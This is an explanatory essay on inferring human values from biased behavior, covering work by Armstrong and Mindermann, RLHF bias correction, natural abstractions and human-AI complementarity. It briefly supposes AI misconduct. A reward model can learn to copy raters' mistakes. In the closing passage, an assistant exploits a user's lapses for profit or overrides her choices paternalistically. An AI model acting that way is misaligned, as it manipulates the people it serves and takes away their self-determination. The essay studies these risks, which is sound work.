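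Dana's lunch, adapted from an example by Evans and colleagues, works the same way. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 to her at the time and −8 one step later, when she feels ill. The café meal is worth 4 at the time and 6 afterwards. The doughnut shop is three steps from her home and the café is five. At home, she values the doughnuts at 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9, and the other values are calculated similarly.

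| | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Total without discounting | 2 | 10 |
| Value to her at home | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Value to her at the shop door | 6.0 | 2.8 |

A woman sets out for a café and ends up with doughnuts, although her values haven't changed on the way. An observer can infer this from her route. In an example from Evans and colleagues, the doughnut shop has another branch nearer her home, and she would probably have gone there if she had wanted doughnuts from the start. If she had foreseen that the shop would tempt her, she would have taken a longer route around it.

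Their program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how well each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience explains the route. After three trips, two of which ended in doughnuts, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. The same kind of program, when it did not allow for impatience, inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also showed the trips to 50 people, of whom 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. The researchers count this as agreement with the program, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result is also compatible with an even split.

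People's judgments may be a poor standard for value learning. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer someone's preferences from the person's choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Both GPT-4o and people tended to assume that the person had chosen rationally. This shared error is particularly bad for value learning, because a system that makes it will mistake lapses for preferences. Such a system would still score high on a test of agreement with human judges.

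Newer work models other sources of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behavior by imperfect memory and infers a person's memory limits from their actions, though it assumes the system already knows how the environment works. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does something similar for limits of attention. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares methods from economics and machine learning, finds relatively little work on distinguishing people who can't work out the best option from people who have false beliefs.

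The difference matters when circumstances change. If Dana walked past the nearer branch because she thought it was closed, she may have wanted doughnuts all along, in which case a route that avoids temptation would make her lunch worse.

### Opposite values, same behavior

More data can't fully solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows the person's behavior, $p(R)$, perfectly in every possible situation can't work out $R$ from that behavior alone.

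Dana's choice at the shop door shows why:

| Value of doughnuts | Value of café | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Takes the best option | Eats doughnuts |
| −1 | +1 | Takes the worst option | Eats doughnuts |
| −1 | +1 | Takes the nearest option | Eats doughnuts |
| 0 | 0 | Takes doughnuts whatever their value | Eats doughnuts |

The first row describes a rational agent with reward $R$, and the second an anti-rational agent with reward $-R$. Watching Dana elsewhere would rule out some explanations, such as always taking the nearest option, but it could never distinguish these two. Both agents act the same way in every situation, because the anti-rational agent's reversed planning cancels its reversed reward. In fact, *any* reward function fits any behavior, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior.

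If the system guesses wrong and brings Dana doughnuts when she values the café, she gets −1 instead of +1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, her average loss is 1 whichever she prefers, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a general theorem that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible.

Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, gives little reason to reject the anti-rational Dana. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning the rational agent with $R$ into the anti-rational agent with $-R$ takes little more than two minus signs, so the programs are almost equally long.

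They also argue that the true description is probably longer than an empty one like the one in the last row, which only has to record the behavior. A realistic account of Dana would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, including, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This second argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. If behavior comes from something like values and an imperfect planner, the shortest program that produces the behavior might contain both. Even then, the minus signs would remain a problem.

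The theorem limits what shared errors can show. A language model that reproduced every human choice, including every mistake, would provide only what Armstrong and Mindermann already assume, a complete description of human behavior. It could predict all of Dana's lunches, but those predictions alone would not distinguish her values from her mistakes.

### Adding assumptions

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people rarely choose the worst option on purpose. This would rule out the possibility that Dana is anti-rational, but it wouldn't settle whether she likes doughnuts or gives in to temptation.

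She might settle it herself by saying she wishes she had gone to the café. But her statement is also behavior, so a system has to assume that she means it and is right about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's views of their own rationality are stable enough. In a 1974 study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and even the order of survey questions can change the values people report. I still think trusting a person's regrets, with exceptions, is much safer than trusting every choice they make.

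*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarizes Armstrong's later proposal for using such statements. The system would collect simple comparisons that a person states or reveals, sort them by level, and combine them from the top down. Dana's wish for doughnuts would be at the bottom. Her wish not to be swayed by them is a preference about her preferences, so it would be higher and help determine how much her wish for doughnuts counts.

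The system could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a strong hand and must decide whether to call, which ends the hand, or fold. She calls. One program that would produce this choice estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls if it is above half. If she runs this program, she wants the money. Another estimates the chance from her opponent's confident manner and calls if it is *below* half. If she runs that one, she wants him to win. An observer who could see the program could infer her aim, provided that the variable labeled "cards" really stands for the cards, but nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

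Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF traditionally assumes people state their preferences rationally and in line with their long-term aims.

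Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, relax this assumption. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' true scores and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better one. If the scores differ by 2, the person picks the better answer 88 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 55 percent when it is 0.1. A choice made with a low $\beta$ therefore says little about the scores. Developers normally use one value of $\beta$ for everyone. Horter and colleagues had a second language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered $\beta$ for the suspicious ones.

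The main test trained the small model Mistral-7B on the preferences of simulated people, who preferred the biased answer three times out of four on questions covering 29 biases. Before training, the model answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time. Training with a fixed $\beta$ lowered this to about 1.7 percent, because the model learned the biases. Training with an adjusted $\beta$ raised it to 67.6 percent.

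The gain was large, but it depended on extra information about which answers were mistakes. The second model sometimes had a bias backwards, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to decide when to reverse its judgments. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the correct direction can't be determined from behavior alone. The gain also depended on how well the second model recognized each bias. Accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-$\beta$ model for the 21 biases the second model detected best, and by no more than 1 point for the four where it was close to guessing.

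Some judgments labeled as mistakes may not be mistakes. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that some apparent biases may only reflect how people interpret the question, and people dispute whether moral judgments such as omission bias are mistakes at all. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They respond that they do so only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

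Other assumptions enter without anyone choosing them, because what a system learns about human values depends partly on the model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on different language models and found that they differed in how they weighted values such as freedom and success against values such as love and family. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of human feedback.

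There may also be no single reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what values mean, and that some values may have no common scale. If Dana has never decided how much health to give up for a given amount of pleasure, any exchange rate a system reports between them is made up.

### Knowing what people value without pursuing it

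A system could separate values from mistakes correctly and still not act on the values. Biologists know that natural selection favored traits that led to more descendants, but many of them use contraception. Understanding evolution doesn't make them want what it selected for.

A hopeful reply is that training can at least target a concept the model shares with humans. Early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness, so natural selection could not have tied their motives to it. Language models, by contrast, may learn concepts such as harm and consent from text before developers fine-tune them. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect their behavior to concepts they already have, which should take fewer examples than teaching those concepts from scratch.

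Human mistakes make it harder to train a model to follow people's considered views. Suppose people rate 100 acts and would, on reflection, take back 10 of the ratings. A model whose goal is to match their considered views agrees with 90 ratings, while a model whose goal is to match the ratings themselves agrees with all 100. Training on the ratings favors the second goal, which a model can learn more easily if it is good at predicting human mistakes. After this kind of training, a close match with the raters' errors would be a warning sign that the model had learned the second goal.

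The hopeful reply also requires the model to have the right concept. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners arrive at the same concepts because the world makes some ways of summarizing it more useful than others. If so, a capable model would have many human concepts whether or not it made human errors.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize this idea in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but may use different internal concepts, and they prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into the other's. Roughly, a concept has to account for everything that different parts of the environment have in common, and it has to be recoverable from more than one of those parts. For example, the bias of a bent coin explains why the tosses resemble one another, and either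 half of a long series of tosses is enough to estimate it. The guarantee holds approximately if a concept meets the conditions approximately.

It is unclear how far this applies to values. People and models don't make the same predictions, as the gambles show, and nobody has shown that a concept like betrayal meets the conditions. Even with a translation, we would know only what the other agent's concepts are, not which of them guide its actions.

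A broader objection is that concepts depend on what a learner needs to do. American law once treated a landowner as owning the air above the land without limit. That concept of ownership suited people who farmed and built on land, but airplanes made it unworkable, and the law changed to let them fly over. An AI system with other tasks might form different concepts from ours.

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that there is a limited set of useful concepts, and that a learner's needs affect only which of them it learns. The image classifiers that relied on texture where people relied on shape fit this answer, since both are real regularities in photographs. But they also show that a system can learn a natural concept that differs from the one people use, so the answer is only partly reassuring.

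### When a shared bias is harmful

Whether a system should share a human bias depends on its job. Humanlike shortcuts may help it predict what a person will do or understand an incomplete request, but they are less useful when it acts on that person's behalf. As Horter and colleagues note, people rely on shortcuts because they lack time and attention, and models don't face the same limits.

Shared biases are also a problem when people use a model to check their own judgment, since an adviser with the same blind spots won't notice what they missed. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much this matters. In their model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity with some error, and the person doesn't know how good the system's estimates are. Giving them positive weight is guaranteed to help only if

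$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the person's errors}}{\text{variance of the person's estimates}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest covariance that the person's errors might have with the system's, and $\delta$ is the smallest covariance that the system's estimates might have with the truth. Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.4, errors make up half the variance of the person's estimates, and the truth and the system's estimates each have a variance of 1. If the person's errors are unrelated to the system's, the person is guaranteed to be able to reduce their average squared error by 8 percent. The guaranteed reduction falls to 2 percent if $\gamma$ is 0.1 and to zero if $\gamma$ is 0.2.

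Byun and Wilder compared people and language models on real forecasting and social science questions, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed weakened the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Shared difficulty may explain much of the correlation, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Whatever the cause, correlated errors make a model less useful as a second opinion.

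Even if people and an AI make different errors, combining their judgments isn't guaranteed to produce better decisions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of items. Combining their judgments raised accuracy only from 68.9 percent for the AI alone to 69.3 percent, partly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and found considerable room for improvement, but the methods they tried achieved little of it on average. People corrected the AI's errors less often when they had its help, even when their overall accuracy rose.

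A system that understands human error without sharing it poses a different danger. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product. An assistant that earned money from the doughnut shop could predict Dana's lapse accurately and exploit it by sending her past the door. Even an assistant that cared only about her real preferences might satisfy them best by taking the choice away from her, because she chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination, so losing the choice would not count as a loss under it.
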